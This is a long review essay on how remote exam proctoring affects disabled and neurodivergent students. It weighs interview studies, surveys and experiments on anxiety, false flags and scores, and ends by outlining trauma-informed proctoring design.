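Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) gives the best-known philosophical account of why one-way watching feels different from an ordinary encounter. It discusses the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Guards in a central tower can see into every cell, but prisoners can't see into the tower. Because prisoners never know when a guard is looking, it is safest to behave as if one always is. They end up policing themselves, even if the tower is empty.

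Loveless applies the idea to remote proctoring, where the student doesn't know when, or whether, anyone is watching. One student compared it to "a one-sided FaceTime". The idea fits recorded and automated proctoring especially well, because universities often don't review the recordings but still expect the camera to deter cheating.

Honest students may restrain all sorts of harmless behaviour during a proctored exam because they can't easily follow the software's unpublished standard for how far a head may move or how long a pause may last. This takes effort without making the exam more honest. A defender of proctoring could reply that self-policing is the point because it keeps students from looking at their notes, but honest students already follow the rules on notes.

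Loveless's main argument draws on the existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre. A person absorbed in a task hardly notices their own body. Sartre imagines a man peering through a keyhole, so engrossed that he gives no thought to himself until he hears footsteps and suddenly sees himself as the other person must see him. A student writing an answer is similarly absorbed, and an alert or a proctor's voice can break their concentration. One candidate, whose live proctor told him not to touch his face, started to worry about whether he could scratch his nose, shift in his chair or look at the ceiling.

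Loveless argues that, in the worst cases, students can no longer judge their own behaviour and see it only as a suspicious stranger would. This describes well what some students report, and it links masking to being watched. But the testimony comes from news articles and opinion pieces about discontent with proctoring, which weakens it as evidence because students who hardly noticed the camera had little reason to talk to a journalist.

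### Forgetting the camera, and feeling calmer at home

Loveless accepts that many students gain more from the flexibility of remote exams than they lose, and that some feel self-conscious for a moment and then forget the proctor. Invigilators in exam halls can be distracting too. Loveless remembers tensing up, unable to concentrate, whenever one passed the desk.

For some students, the exam hall itself is the problem. In Jaap and colleagues' survey of 119 of the Edinburgh students, one wrote that sitting the exam at home prevented the last-minute nerves of waiting half an hour in a lecture theatre. Another felt more relaxed because they could walk about, take quicker toilet breaks and talk things through out loud. Autistic students who are sensitive to noise or bright light may gain even more from a room they can control.

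Others found exams at home harder. About half of the students surveyed were more anxious before the home exam than they had been before exams in the computer lab, often because they feared the connection would fail, and most preferred the lab. Some liked its familiarity, and some were uncomfortable bringing an important exam into their personal space.

The Edinburgh exams had no cameras, so they show how taking an exam at home may help students, but not how much of that benefit would remain under proctoring. A student who dreads the lecture theatre would still avoid it, but proctoring software may flag walking about and talking aloud, which helped one student to relax. Whether a proctored exam at home is easier than one in an exam hall could therefore depend on what a student finds difficult about the hall and on what the instructor allows.

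Sitting several proctored exams without anything bad happening might also help. The autistic adults in van Asselt's interviews disagreed about whether people get used to rejection. A few felt they had developed "calluses on the soul", while others said each new hurt made them more sensitive. A student in the second group might get through three uneventful exams and then find the fourth much harder because of a single false flag.

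## What do disabled students say happens in a proctored exam?

The most detailed accounts come from the sixteen US students whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed. Several described worry and the effort of sitting still, as one would expect from the laboratory research. They also described simpler problems, such as having no way to tell the proctor they needed the toilet.

### Who took part in the interviews

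The researchers looked for adult students at US colleges who had official exam accommodations and had used a proctoring system in the previous two years. They found five participants at their own university, the University of Washington, through emails from academic advisers, social media posts and flyers at the testing centre for disabled students. They then recruited thirteen more through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to hear a wider range of experiences. Two people did not qualify. Each participant received $15 to $20 for an hour on Zoom.

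The interviewers asked students what they thought the system recorded, whether they had ever feared being accused of cheating, and whether proctoring had ever stopped them from meeting a need. The team labelled passages in the transcripts with codes such as "overthinking" or "used to it" and grouped the codes into three themes. Kwapisz and colleagues warn against generalising from these themes and don't present them as objective measurements.

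Fifteen of the sixteen students reported a mental health or psychological disability, seven a learning disability, seven a physical disability and three a loss of vision; students could choose more than one. The researchers did not count autism, ADHD or anxiety disorders separately. Their form gave anxiety as an example of a psychological disability and ADHD as an example of a learning disability. One of the students quoted mentions having ADHD, another mentions an anxiety disorder, and none mentions being autistic. The interviews are therefore much more informative about students with mental health conditions than about autistic students.

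The study had no comparison group of students without accommodations, so it can't show that disabled students find proctoring harder than their classmates do. The analysis also omits most of what participants said about unproctored exams. Students who had used only a lockdown browser could take part, and some participants sat their proctored exams at a testing centre instead of at home. Asking students what they did to avoid an accusation may have encouraged them to talk about fear, since the question implies that they did something.

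### How worry about the camera takes over

Kwapisz and colleagues describe a cycle in which the camera makes a student anxious, and the student starts to fear that somebody will mistake their behaviour for cheating. The student then tries to control how they look and move, which distracts them from the exam and makes them more anxious.

A PhD student described a racing heart, a dry mouth and an urge to run away from their desk. Another student said that the camera made students with anxiety disorders "a little bit more nervous" and affected their accuracy. A student who liked to take her time worried that the proctor would think she was slow. Using extra time can therefore be awkward, because it also means spending longer on camera. A veteran feared that proctors would laugh at her nail-biting, her fidget toy or her T-shirts about her military service.

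When students feared a misunderstanding, it was often over something the exam allowed. One worried about looking down at scrap paper that the instructor had permitted. Another, in an open-book exam, worried about leaving the exam page to open an online textbook. She stopped worrying when she reminded herself that the rules allowed it, which suggests that clear rules can sometimes break the cycle early.

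Students then tried to look innocent. They sat up straight, stared at the screen or tidied their materials into view. The veteran put a sign on her wall telling her to keep her hands out of her mouth. The PhD student, who has ADHD and stims, tried to stay still and look straight ahead but could not. Their hands flapped and their feet moved. They began to think the people watching must find them crazy, and their thoughts spiralled. The student also had a panic attack, which they attributed to the proctoring. They considered giving up but finished the exam by reminding themselves how much they wanted the degree.

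Seven of the sixteen students said that proctoring harmed their concentration. One told the disability office that they were too focused on the person watching to think about the test, and the university let them take exams without video. This is the closest the study comes to a trial of the cycle, because the student's disability stayed the same when the video was removed. Kwapisz and colleagues do not report whether the student's concentration improved.

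Two students rushed through their exams, one to end the discomfort and the other because she hoped a shorter recording would contain fewer flags and take her instructor less time to review. Students who rush for these reasons may lose much of the benefit of the extra time their university gives them.

The PhD student described almost the whole cycle. Most of the others described only one or two steps, which the researchers joined together. Kwapisz and colleagues note that a student in an earlier interview study by Gin and colleagues described something similar. The cycle also fits research on anxiety and working memory, but nobody has measured students' anxiety and attention repeatedly during a proctored exam to see whether each step leads to the next.

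### When the student can't get help

Some of the worst experiences came from being unable to reach the proctor and had little to do with fear. One student, a veteran, needed to leave the exam to change a wet diaper but could not find a way to contact the proctor, so she sat in it until she had finished. Other students explained their movements aloud, hoping that somebody was listening. One would show the camera the pain medication they had just fetched, and sometimes also emailed the instructor afterwards.

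A live proctor was not always more helpful. One student uses a screen magnifier and leans towards the screen to see better. The proctor kept flagging her for both, and her test ended halfway through when she reached the maximum number of flags. She explained why she was moving, but the proctor replied that they were following procedure. She later retook the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less often. Her experience suggests that a disabled student's result can depend on which proctor they get.

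*Ableism And Disability Discrimination In New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a report from the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, includes Courtney Bergan's account of taking the LSAT with a remote proctor. Bergan is neurodivergent and has PTSD, low vision and Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue condition. Their approved accommodations included extended time, and breaks between sections to use the toilet, eat and take medication. According to Bergan, the proctor, from ProctorU, refused to let them leave the camera's view to use the toilet or get their medication. By the last section, Bergan was "just clicking through answers" to get to the end.

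Bergan became terrified of taking the bar exam with similar technology, partly because an eye condition causes eye movements they can't control. Brown and colleagues do not include a response from ProctorU or the testing body, so it is unclear why the proctor refused Bergan's approved accommodations. The proctor may not have known about them, or may have known and applied the ordinary rules anyway.

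Several of Kwapisz and colleagues' participants reported milder versions of the same problem. The system cut off one student's extra time, another waited a long time for accommodations, and the student with the magnifier had to request hers again for every test. Three students lost exam time to technical faults. When one asked the instructor for help, the instructor referred the student to the proctoring company.

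Staff at Western Connecticut State University explain in *AccessAbility Services* that students who use screen readers can't complete Proctorio's pre-exam identity scan. They also warn that Proctorio may flag students with visual impairments because it can't track their eyes, and ask instructors to ignore these flags. A blind student whom Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed didn't know whether there were cameras in the testing centre as well as on the computer. She wanted to hear a voice or some background noise so that she would know a real person was there.

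### Students who accepted or valued proctoring

The veteran who could not reach a proctor was also one of the strongest supporters of online exams. She had taken a quiz while in hospital, and she thought students who would once have missed exams or dropped out could now continue. She was used to people watching her to make sure she hadn't fallen, so being watched on camera felt similar. Even so, she was more comfortable with a professor in a classroom, because she knew who was there.

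Most participants accepted some loss of privacy to prevent cheating, or at least understood the reason for it. The student with the magnifier had heard classmates say openly that they were using ChatGPT for their work, and understood why instructors wanted proctoring. But she objected to getting more flags than her classmates when she was only using her accommodations.

Proctored exams gave a few students more privacy. The student with the magnifier used the testing centre's computers, so she didn't have to install the software on her own computer. Another liked getting her marks electronically because she felt no pressure to share them with classmates.

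Others were not very bothered. Two said they could forget about the monitoring. One of them was glad that the screen didn't show the proctor's face, although other participants disliked being watched by someone they couldn't see. A third felt that he had agreed to the monitoring and should honor that agreement. A fourth had worked with his university's IT staff to find an arrangement that met his needs with as little intrusion as possible, and he thought it was about as good as it could be.

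Some of this acceptance was closer to resignation. One student said that you don't really have a choice when everyone uses online proctoring. The student who stopped using video also accepted some monitoring in exchange for working from home. Several students described both serious drawbacks and real benefits, so it would be a mistake to divide them into those whom proctoring harms and those whom it doesn't.

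Healthy Debate reported during the pandemic that some Canadian students, like some of the Edinburgh medical students, found exams at home less stressful than three hours in a crowded gymnasium with instructors watching.

### How common are these experiences?

Interviews can show that something happens and how. If one student sat in a wet diaper because she couldn't contact anybody, then a system with no way to contact anybody can cause that harm. A single credible case is enough for a university to look for the fault, but it doesn't show how many other students have had the same problem.

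Even if the sixteen students had been chosen at random, with seven reporting trouble concentrating, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 70%. But the students volunteered, and people with strong feelings about proctoring may have been more likely to do so, while the most anxious students may have avoided an hour of questions on Zoom. Because the interviews were flexible conversations, some of the other nine may also have had trouble concentrating without mentioning it.

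A larger survey gives a better idea of how many students worry about false flags. *Out of my control* (Pokorny, Ballen and colleagues, 2023) drew on 375 usable responses from students in 11 biology courses at three US research universities in spring 2021. All the courses used Proctorio, Respondus LockDown Browser or both. Of the 264 students who rated all ten listed concerns, 68.3% were very concerned about being wrongly flagged by the software, 58.0% about technical difficulties and 53.1% about being wrongly flagged by their professor.

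Fear of a false accusation is common among students, and some connected their worries to a disability or mental health problem. One student with ADHD wrote that they looked around the room to think and always worried that this would get them flagged. Another had to fidget, and said that rules against it made their test anxiety worse.

The researchers also asked an open question about students' biggest concern. About 61 of the 285 who answered (21.4%) described stress, anxiety or other emotional distress. Twenty-two students mentioned a disability, medical condition or mental health problem without being asked, and 15 of them (68%) described harm to their mental health.

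Students were more likely to mention a diagnosis if it was part of their complaint, so these two percentages don't show that proctoring distresses disabled students three times as often. A student with ADHD who had no trouble with the software had little reason to mention the ADHD. Pokorny and colleagues did not ask everyone about disability, and they think their count of 22 may be far too low. They could have made a fair comparison by asking all 375 students.

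Despite this weakness, the survey supports some of the interview findings. One respondent usually finished proctored tests as early as possible to shorten the distress, as did two of Kwapisz and colleagues' participants. Different researchers found this behaviour in different students, so it is unlikely to result from how one team asked its questions. The survey also asked about technical problems. All 259 students who answered that question had experienced at least one, and 21% said the software had failed to detect their face.

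Most students said their instructor had explained how and why the course used proctoring. Of these students, 66% said the explanation made them feel no different, 28% felt better for it and 6% felt worse. Knowing why a university uses the software may not help a student who wants to know whether rocking will trigger a flag. One respondent complained of not knowing how the software decides what counts as cheating.

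The students didn't seem to think that proctoring had solved cheating. On average, they guessed that 21.2% of their classmates cheated in remotely proctored exams and 11.6% in exams held in person, though they mostly could not see whether classmates cheated. Only eight students wrote that their classmates' cheating was a concern.

Brown and colleagues make the stronger claim that disabled students are more likely to be flagged by both human proctors and software. This is plausible, but their sources are an earlier article by Brown, two articles by Shea Swauger, a critic of proctoring, and concerns that the National Disabled Law Students Association collected about online bar exams. The association published these concerns in July 2020, three months before California's remote exam (Washington Lawyer, 2021), so many of the students were describing what they expected to happen. None of these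 sources compares flag rates.

Aydemir (2026), in *Online exams buffer the anxiety-procrastination-achievement pathway for distance learners with disabilities*, surveyed 667 distance learners in Türkiye but did not study proctoring. Aydemir asked every participant about disability, and 118 had officially recognised disabilities. Their university lets students choose between supervised exams at a centre and online exams, which check identity at login but don't monitor students continuously. On a test anxiety scale from 10 to 50, disabled students averaged 34.4 and the others 31.9.

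Disabled students who put off their work tended to have lower grades, but this link was weaker among those who had chosen online exams. The link between anxiety and grades did not differ reliably between exam formats. Students chose their own format, so those who chose online exams may have differed in other ways. Aydemir also grouped together students with conditions as different as heart disease, hearing loss and mental disorders, and reported no separate figure for neurodivergent students. The study offers some support for letting disabled students take exams at home without continuous monitoring.

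The number of students at risk could still be large. According to ABA Journal's *About 1 in 5 law students have a disability, new survey finds*, about 20% of US law students reported a disability in 2025, and 55% of those reported attention deficit disorder or ADHD. That is about 22 of every 200 law students. If proctoring seriously distressed only one in ten of them, that would be about two of every 200.

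### People who never got to take the remote exam

Interviews with people who have used proctoring leave out those the rules excluded. In September 2020, three disabled people sued the State Bar of California over its October online exam. According to Legal Aid at Work (2020), one of the organisations behind the lawsuit, the State Bar excluded disabled candidates from the remote exam if they couldn't stay in front of the webcam for a whole section or if they needed a paper exam, physical scratch paper or screen-reading software.

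One of the three candidates needed unscheduled toilet breaks, and another couldn't use a screen for long periods. Brown and colleagues mention ADHD as a reason for needing scratch paper. The candidates offered to accept far more monitoring than other people faced. They would have shown their workspace on Zoom with a second device, explained each unscheduled break before taking it, and filmed the bathroom before using it. The State Bar refused and told them to sit the exam in person, although some disabled people were at greater risk from COVID-19. Law360 reported that on 30 September a judge declined to order the State Bar to provide the accommodations at home before the case was decided.

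Other candidates had to do extra work before they could sit the exam. Jordan Berger asked a doctor to observe her fidgeting because she knew no other way to prove to the bar examiners that she wasn't cheating. In Illinois, a candidate named Karp could not take the remote exam because her disability makes her sensitive to light. After a disability rights group sent a letter on her behalf, the state's bar authorities let her take a paper exam alone in a hotel room while a proctor watched over Zoom, much as the California candidates had proposed.

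## Does remote proctoring raise anxiety or lower scores?

Many students say that being watched makes them more anxious, and average scores are usually slightly lower in proctored exams. But scores can also be lower because fewer students cheated, and most studies can't separate that effect from the effect of distress.

In a hypothetical class of 100 students, ten look up answers when nobody is watching and gain 20 points each, which raises the class average from 70 to 72. Proctoring stops them, and the average returns to 70. In a second class of 100, nobody cheats, but the camera lowers the scores of 20 anxious students by 10 points each, so the average also drops from 72 to 70. A university that sees only the averages can't tell whether proctoring made the marks fairer, as in the first class, or less fair, as in the second.

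An unchanged average doesn't rule out harm either. If the other 80 students in the second class concentrated better on camera and gained 2.5 points each, their gains would cancel out the anxious students' losses.

Results also depend on what researchers compare remote proctoring with. Many compare it with an unsupervised exam, where cheating is easy. Others compare it with a supervised exam hall or testing centre. Somebody watches both groups in these studies, so cheating is a less likely explanation for a difference in scores, but the groups differ in their surroundings and equipment, and often in which students chose each exam.

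### How much lower are average scores?

The meta-analysis of 49 studies mentioned earlier found that people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without proctoring. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 2 points, the same as the drop in the invented classes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average unproctored person would do better than about 58% of proctored people. According to *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, the gap was larger when people could easily look up the answers online. The stakes, other measures against cheating, and the choice between paper and computer did not significantly change the gap.

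This pattern fits cheating better than anxiety. Anxiety should lower scores most on questions that need a lot of working memory, such as reasoning puzzles, but the answers to these are usually hard to look up. Still, an average can hide a minority who do much worse, and the meta-analysts suggested that people may be less anxious without a proctor. The studies they analyzed appeared between 2001 and 2017, so few participants are likely to have worried that software would flag them.

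The same overview covers 14 studies, most of them newer, that compared scores with and without proctoring, mainly in university exams. Proctored students did worse in nine, scores did not differ in two, and results were mixed in three. For intelligence tests, however, five of nine studies showed no significant difference. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 295 American adults to record on video. Those they did not record did better on questions whose answers they could look up, but no better on the rest.

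In January 2021, lecturers at a Spanish university randomly chose which of 412 microeconomics students had to keep their webcams on during an online, closed-book final exam. The students on camera scored about a third of a standard deviation lower, or about a quarter after allowing for earlier marks and other differences. They took as long as the others and skipped as many questions, which the lecturers saw as evidence against anxiety. But the lecturers did not measure anxiety directly, and a worried student could misread a question and still answer it on time.

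Landys (2025), in *Enhancing Online STEM Education*, compared six sections of her online biology course at a US university, the first four without proctoring and the last two with Proctorio, which the university had just adopted. Scores were lower with Proctorio, and the drop was larger for students of lower socioeconomic status. These students may have had noisier homes and older computers, or relied more on sharing answers. Students in the proctored sections kept better attitudes towards biology, which suggests that proctoring did not simply make the course worse for everyone.

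### Does the test still measure the same thing?

For *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, researchers at Trier University in Germany also tested 226 adults online in spring 2025. The tests took about two hours and covered reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas). Of the people willing to have a webcam on, the researchers randomly picked 74 to film and left 75 unfilmed. The other 77 had refused the webcam and took the tests without it.

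The researchers first checked for measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in every group. If a memory test is invariant, two people with equally good memories have the same expected score on each task, even if only one of them is on camera. But if unfilmed people photograph a list of numbers instead of learning it, that task becomes easier for them, and their scores partly reflect their willingness to use a phone. Comparing the two groups' averages would then not show which group had the better memory.

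Reasoning, processing speed and divergent thinking passed this check, but memory did not. Cheating probably explains some of the problem, since three of the 74 filmed participants cheated even on camera, for example by photographing the screen or writing notes. It doesn't explain everything, because only two of the four memory tasks that worked differently between groups were relatively harder for filmed people. One was relatively harder for unfilmed people, and one had a mixed pattern.

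Being filmed had no significant overall effect on scores. Filmed participants did slightly better in reasoning and processing speed and slightly worse in memory, but the differences could easily be due to chance. They scored significantly higher in divergent thinking than people who had refused the webcam. That comparison is weaker because people chose whether to refuse, and those who did may have been less motivated.

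With about 75 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the meta-analysis. Detecting a gap of 0.20 as reliably would take about 390 people per group. The researchers also point out that comparing whole groups may miss effects limited to a few individuals, such as people who cheat. The same applies to a few people who panic on camera.

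### Students who are already anxious

Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, studied 631 students in a large introductory psychology course at a university in the American Midwest. For the final exam, 44 students chose ProctorU, with a live proctor watching by webcam, and 587 chose a supervised computer testing centre. In the first week of the semester, all of them had completed the Westside Test Anxiety Scale, in which people rate ten statements about worrying and losing focus in exams. The scale measures trait test anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious about tests, rather than the state anxiety someone feels during a particular exam.

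The two groups had almost the same average score, 155 out of 200 with ProctorU and 156 in the testing centre. But higher anxiety was more strongly associated with lower scores in the ProctorU group (a correlation of −0.44) than among all the students (−0.17). Anxiety was associated with about 20% of the variation in scores in the ProctorU group and 3% overall. ProctorU students with an anxiety score of at least 29, the median, averaged 144.6 on the exam, while the less anxious ones averaged 162.3, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. The more anxious students also tended to feel less comfortable with the proctor.

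The claim that online proctoring harms anxious students is often based on this result, but the result is fragile. With 44 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.65 to −0.17. The difference between the two correlations was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The paper prints a test statistic of 0.47, which doesn't match that p-value, but recalculating it from the correlations gives about 1.9, which does.

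A more important weakness is that Woldeab and Brothen did not directly compare anxious ProctorU students with equally anxious students in the testing centre. If scores were about as spread out in the centre as under ProctorU, the centre's correlation of −0.17 would mean a gap of roughly 7 points between the more and less anxious halves, compared with 18 points under ProctorU. Some of the extra gap would come from calm ProctorU students doing better than average, so the anxious ones may have lost fewer points than the 18-point gap suggests. Students also chose where to take the exam, and perhaps the well-prepared ones liked the convenience of ProctorU while some anxious students used it for other reasons.

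Anxious students may also know less of the material, which could explain both their anxiety and their lower marks. *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For* followed 309 medical students as they prepared for a high-stakes exam on a digital learning platform. After the researchers controlled for the knowledge students had shown during preparation and in mock exams, anxiety did not predict their exam results. The study did not compare types of proctoring, but it shows why a correlation between anxiety and marks is not enough to conclude that anxiety lowers marks.

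Woldeab and Brothen returned to the subject during the pandemic in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (2021), surveying 237 students who all had to use Proctorio. More anxious students did slightly worse on the exams, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24, but not on coursework. Worry about false flags was almost unrelated to exam scores. After the researchers controlled for general test anxiety, the link between anxiety about proctoring and final exam scores was not statistically significant.

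They then predicted final exam scores from ability, coursework, practice attempts and the three mid-semester exams. Adding anxiety did not improve the prediction, so they concluded that anxiety had no direct effect on the scores. But the mid-semester exams also used Proctorio. If the camera lowered an anxious student's score by five points on every exam, the mid-semester scores would already include that loss, and anxiety would add little to the prediction. The analysis therefore can't show that proctoring was harmless. The students who answered the survey also had higher marks than those who didn't, so some of the students who struggled most are probably missing from the data.

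*Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring* (Hall, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared 384 pharmacy students' scores before and after exams moved online in March 2020. University staff proctored the online exams on Zoom, each watching up to 24 students. First-year students' scores fell significantly, and second-year students' scores rose significantly. Students with low, moderate and high trait test anxiety did not differ significantly in how much their scores changed.

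This is some evidence against the 2019 result, from a larger group that had no choice about switching. But the pandemic began at the same time, teaching moved online, and the second-year students started a different course halfway through the semester. Since results for the two year groups moved in opposite directions, something other than proctoring must have affected at least one of them.

### Evidence from other experiments

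Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez (2024), in *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?*, studied 567 economics students at a public university in Illinois. Each student took three online midterms and could use notes and books but not get help from other people. The researchers randomly assigned each student one midterm to take on their laptop in a classroom with a human proctor, which avoided the problem of students choosing their own exam. The other two midterms were unsupervised.

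Students scored 7.8 points lower out of 100 when supervised, and the loss was larger for anxious students. The researchers measured anxiety by averaging each student's answers on the Westside scale, which gave a score from 1 to 5. They estimated that each extra point on the scale was associated with a further loss of 2.8 exam points. By their estimate, supervision lowered scores by about 2 points for the least anxious students, 8 for those in the middle of the scale and 13 for the most anxious. However, the relationship with anxiety was significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require.

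Even a reliable relationship would not prove that supervision distressed anxious students. They may be more tempted to cheat when nobody is watching, and would then lose more points under supervision. The effect also seemed to come mostly from highly anxious men, and when the researchers divided students by grade average as well, none of the results for anxiety was significant. Because the proctor was in a classroom, we can't tell from this experiment how a webcam at home would affect students.

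According to Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, found that human proctors lowered scores more than a remote proctoring tool did. This could mean that remote proctoring is less stressful, or that students found it easier to cheat at home.

*Watching you watching me* (McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether proctoring lowers scores by raising anxiety. It compared 112 students in three online psychology courses, each of which had one section with a proctored first exam and one without proctoring. The proctored students scored lower, whether or not the exam was open-book. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, test anxiety accounted for part of the difference.

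This supports what many students have reported, but it is a conference poster, and its abstract gives no effect sizes. A mediation analysis also assumes that nothing else connects anxiety with scores. A student who planned to look up the answers might become anxious on learning that the exam is proctored, and then do badly because they haven't studied. The analysis could count that student's lost marks as harm from anxiety.

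### What medical students and doctors reported

*Remote versus on-site proctored exam* (Andreou, Peters and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of 472 candidates who took a Belgian admission test for general practice training remotely with those of 121 who took it on campus. The averages were almost identical, at 77.2% and 77.0%, and a true gap of more than about 4 percentage points in either direction is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that remote proctoring works well enough for most people who choose it. But candidates who dreaded the software could take the test on campus instead, so the similar averages may partly reflect the benefit of having a choice.

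Afterwards, 304 of the remote candidates answered a questionnaire. Some found the software reassuring because somebody could help if the technology failed. Others were afraid it would flag innocent behaviour as cheating. One kept having to remember "not to look upwards or left and right" instead of just thinking about the question, much like the students Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed. The software marked 22 candidates as suspicious, all because of background noise, and reviewers found no cheating. During the exam, proctors warned two people to stop talking to themselves.

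Meulmeester, Dubois and colleagues surveyed 597 medical students at Leiden University in the Netherlands for *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test* (2021). About 45% thought universities should be allowed to use proctoring for the progress test, 32% were neutral, and fewer than a quarter disagreed. If proctoring would prevent delays to their studies, 77% accepted it.

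Nevertheless, about 69% of the students feared that the university would invalidate their test even though they had not cheated, and 62% mentioned looking away from the webcam as something the software might treat as cheating. But 60% also said they were confident that their test would not be invalidated, so at least 29% must have agreed with both statements. These students may have trusted the system in general and still feared being accused.

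The Leiden students had just finished an unproctored practice test and were asked to imagine that it had been proctored. Most had taken a real exam with Proctorio before, so they knew what proctoring was like, but their answers can't show how anxious they would have been during a proctored exam. Only 35% of the students invited took part. The survey is better evidence of whether students accept proctoring than of how it affects them.

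### Is it the exam or the camera?

Most students in Woldeab and Brothen's 2021 survey agreed that proctored exams were more stressful. But in an anonymous course evaluation, only 22 students described anxiety or worry about the final exam or Proctorio. The researchers put this at 6.6% of the 332 students who finished the course, but 14% is a fairer figure because only 155 students completed the evaluation. One student with a diagnosed anxiety disorder said Proctorio was very stressful, and another felt as if someone was always looking over their shoulder.

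In 2024, Woldeab and Brothen argued that the exam, not the technology, makes students anxious, and that students' general level of anxiety, or trait anxiety, may matter most. Trait anxiety probably explains a lot, because anxious people tend to be anxious in many kinds of exam. But a person watched every student in their 2019 study, and every student in the 2021 study used Proctorio. Neither study shows how the same students would have felt without a proctor, so the camera could have added to their anxiety.

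Results are also hard to compare because researchers ask about different things, such as trait anxiety, comfort with the proctor, or worry about being flagged. Woldeab and Brothen (2026), in *Students’ Experiences with Online Proctoring*, note that the field has no standard questionnaire and have begun developing one with a sample of 321 undergraduates. A shared questionnaire would make small studies easier to combine, but researchers would still need to give it under both proctored and unproctored conditions to measure the effect of proctoring.

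None of these experiments reports separate results for autistic students or students with ADHD. Trait test anxiety is the nearest substitute, but a poor one, because a calm student with ADHD might lose marks from having to sit still, while an autistic student with severe test anxiety might be glad to avoid a crowded exam hall.

### A study that could separate cheating from distress

A better study would ask volunteers about trait anxiety and any diagnosis several weeks before the test, because people who have just had a bad experience on camera may rate themselves as more anxious than they would have earlier. Researchers would then randomly decide whom to watch and give everyone a task on which cheating can't help.

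Suppose the results looked like this, on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Average score | Not watched | Watched | Cost of being watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxious students | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| More anxious students | 66 | 61 | 5 |

Anxious students score lower even when nobody is watching, so comparing only the two watched groups would exaggerate the harm. The figure of interest is the extra cost to anxious students:

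extra cost = (66 − 61) − (70 − 69) = 4 points

To have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of 4 points, the study would need about 200 people in each of the four groups, or 800 in total. It could be much smaller if everyone took two versions of the test, one watched and one not, in random order. If scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.7, about 120 people would be enough, half of them more anxious and half less anxious. But people who panic in the watched test may still be upset when they take the unwatched one.

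A suitable task is hard to find. Processing-speed tasks, such as quickly crossing out every matching symbol, are difficult to cheat on because looking anything up wastes time. But they need little working memory, so worry may not affect scores much. Reasoning puzzles need more working memory and were difficult to cheat on until recently. The Trier researchers warned in 2025 that AI tools could soon make cheating easier, and a participant at home can now photograph a puzzle and ask a chatbot.

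Researchers could instead run the experiment in small private rooms, with computers they provide and no phones. Nobody could cheat, with or without the proctoring software, so any average difference would come from the software or the feeling of being watched. This setup would leave out the discomfort of filming one's own bedroom and the noise of a shared home, which a later study could test.

The participants would also need something to lose. The Trier volunteers had little reason to fear the camera because they were paid the same however well they did. Researchers could offer a bonus for correct answers and withhold it from anyone a reviewer judged to have cheated. That would create some fear of a false flag, although losing a few pounds is much less frightening than a misconduct hearing.

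To study neurodivergent students, researchers would need enough autistic students and students with ADHD to analyse each group separately, including some with low test anxiety. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a larger drop in scores came from the condition or from the anxiety that often accompanies it. They should ask about traits as well as diagnoses, because many students have never had an assessment.

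Finally, participants must be free to stop, and the researchers would have to count everyone who does, because proctored people were more likely to withdraw in Karim and colleagues' experiment. A student who leaves when the webcam comes on has no score, so comparing only completed tests would miss some of the people proctoring affects most.

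## What would a trauma-informed proctored exam look like?

Trauma-informed design means designing a service on the assumption that some of its users have lived through trauma, and trying not to trigger or repeat that trauma. No published trial appears to have tested a complete trauma-informed proctoring system, but researchers and universities have proposed most of the parts, and some evidence supports a few of them.

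### Where the idea comes from

The best-known framework for trauma-informed practice comes from a US health agency, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2014). At a SAMHSA conference in 1994, women who had survived trauma described how standard hospital practices brought back memories of abuse. The agency came to believe that good treatment isn't enough if the institution providing it frightens people. Its examples of harmful practices include restraining psychiatric patients and disciplining students harshly.

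SAMHSA's definition of trauma has three parts: an event, the person's experience of it, and its lasting harmful effects. Two people can go through the same event and only one of them suffer trauma. The framework has six principles:

- safety
- trustworthiness and transparency
- peer support
- collaboration and mutuality
- empowerment, voice and choice
- attention to cultural, historical and gender issues

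SAMHSA doesn't prescribe procedures, so a university has to work out for itself what "safety" means in front of a webcam.

Teachers have applied these ideas mainly to deadlines and course content. ExamSoft's *Trauma-Informed Pedagogy* (2022) recommends flexible deadlines, a predictable syllabus, care with distressing exam questions, and an ungraded question that asks students how they are. It doesn't cover cameras or flags. *Exams*, from BCcampus, an organisation that supports colleges in British Columbia, considers the exam hall. An exam in an auditorium with several hundred people also tests how well students shut out distractions, so moving everyone back to a hall wouldn't necessarily be trauma-informed.

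In 2022, a group of researchers brought these principles to computing by proposing "trauma-informed computing". *When Sounds Hurt and Voices Aren't Heard* (Ammari, 2026) explains that they wanted designers to expect that users may carry trauma and to avoid reawakening it. This can conflict with ordinary security advice, which recommends red warnings and words like "danger" because people notice them. A red band across an exam screen could panic a student who is already on the alert for threats.

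### How it differs from an accommodation

Unlike an accommodation, a trauma-informed change applies to every student, without paperwork. SAMHSA recommends "universal precautions", a term from medicine, where staff wear gloves with every patient because they can't tell who has an infection. In a trauma-informed exam, a student could take a break without having to tell anyone they had been assaulted.

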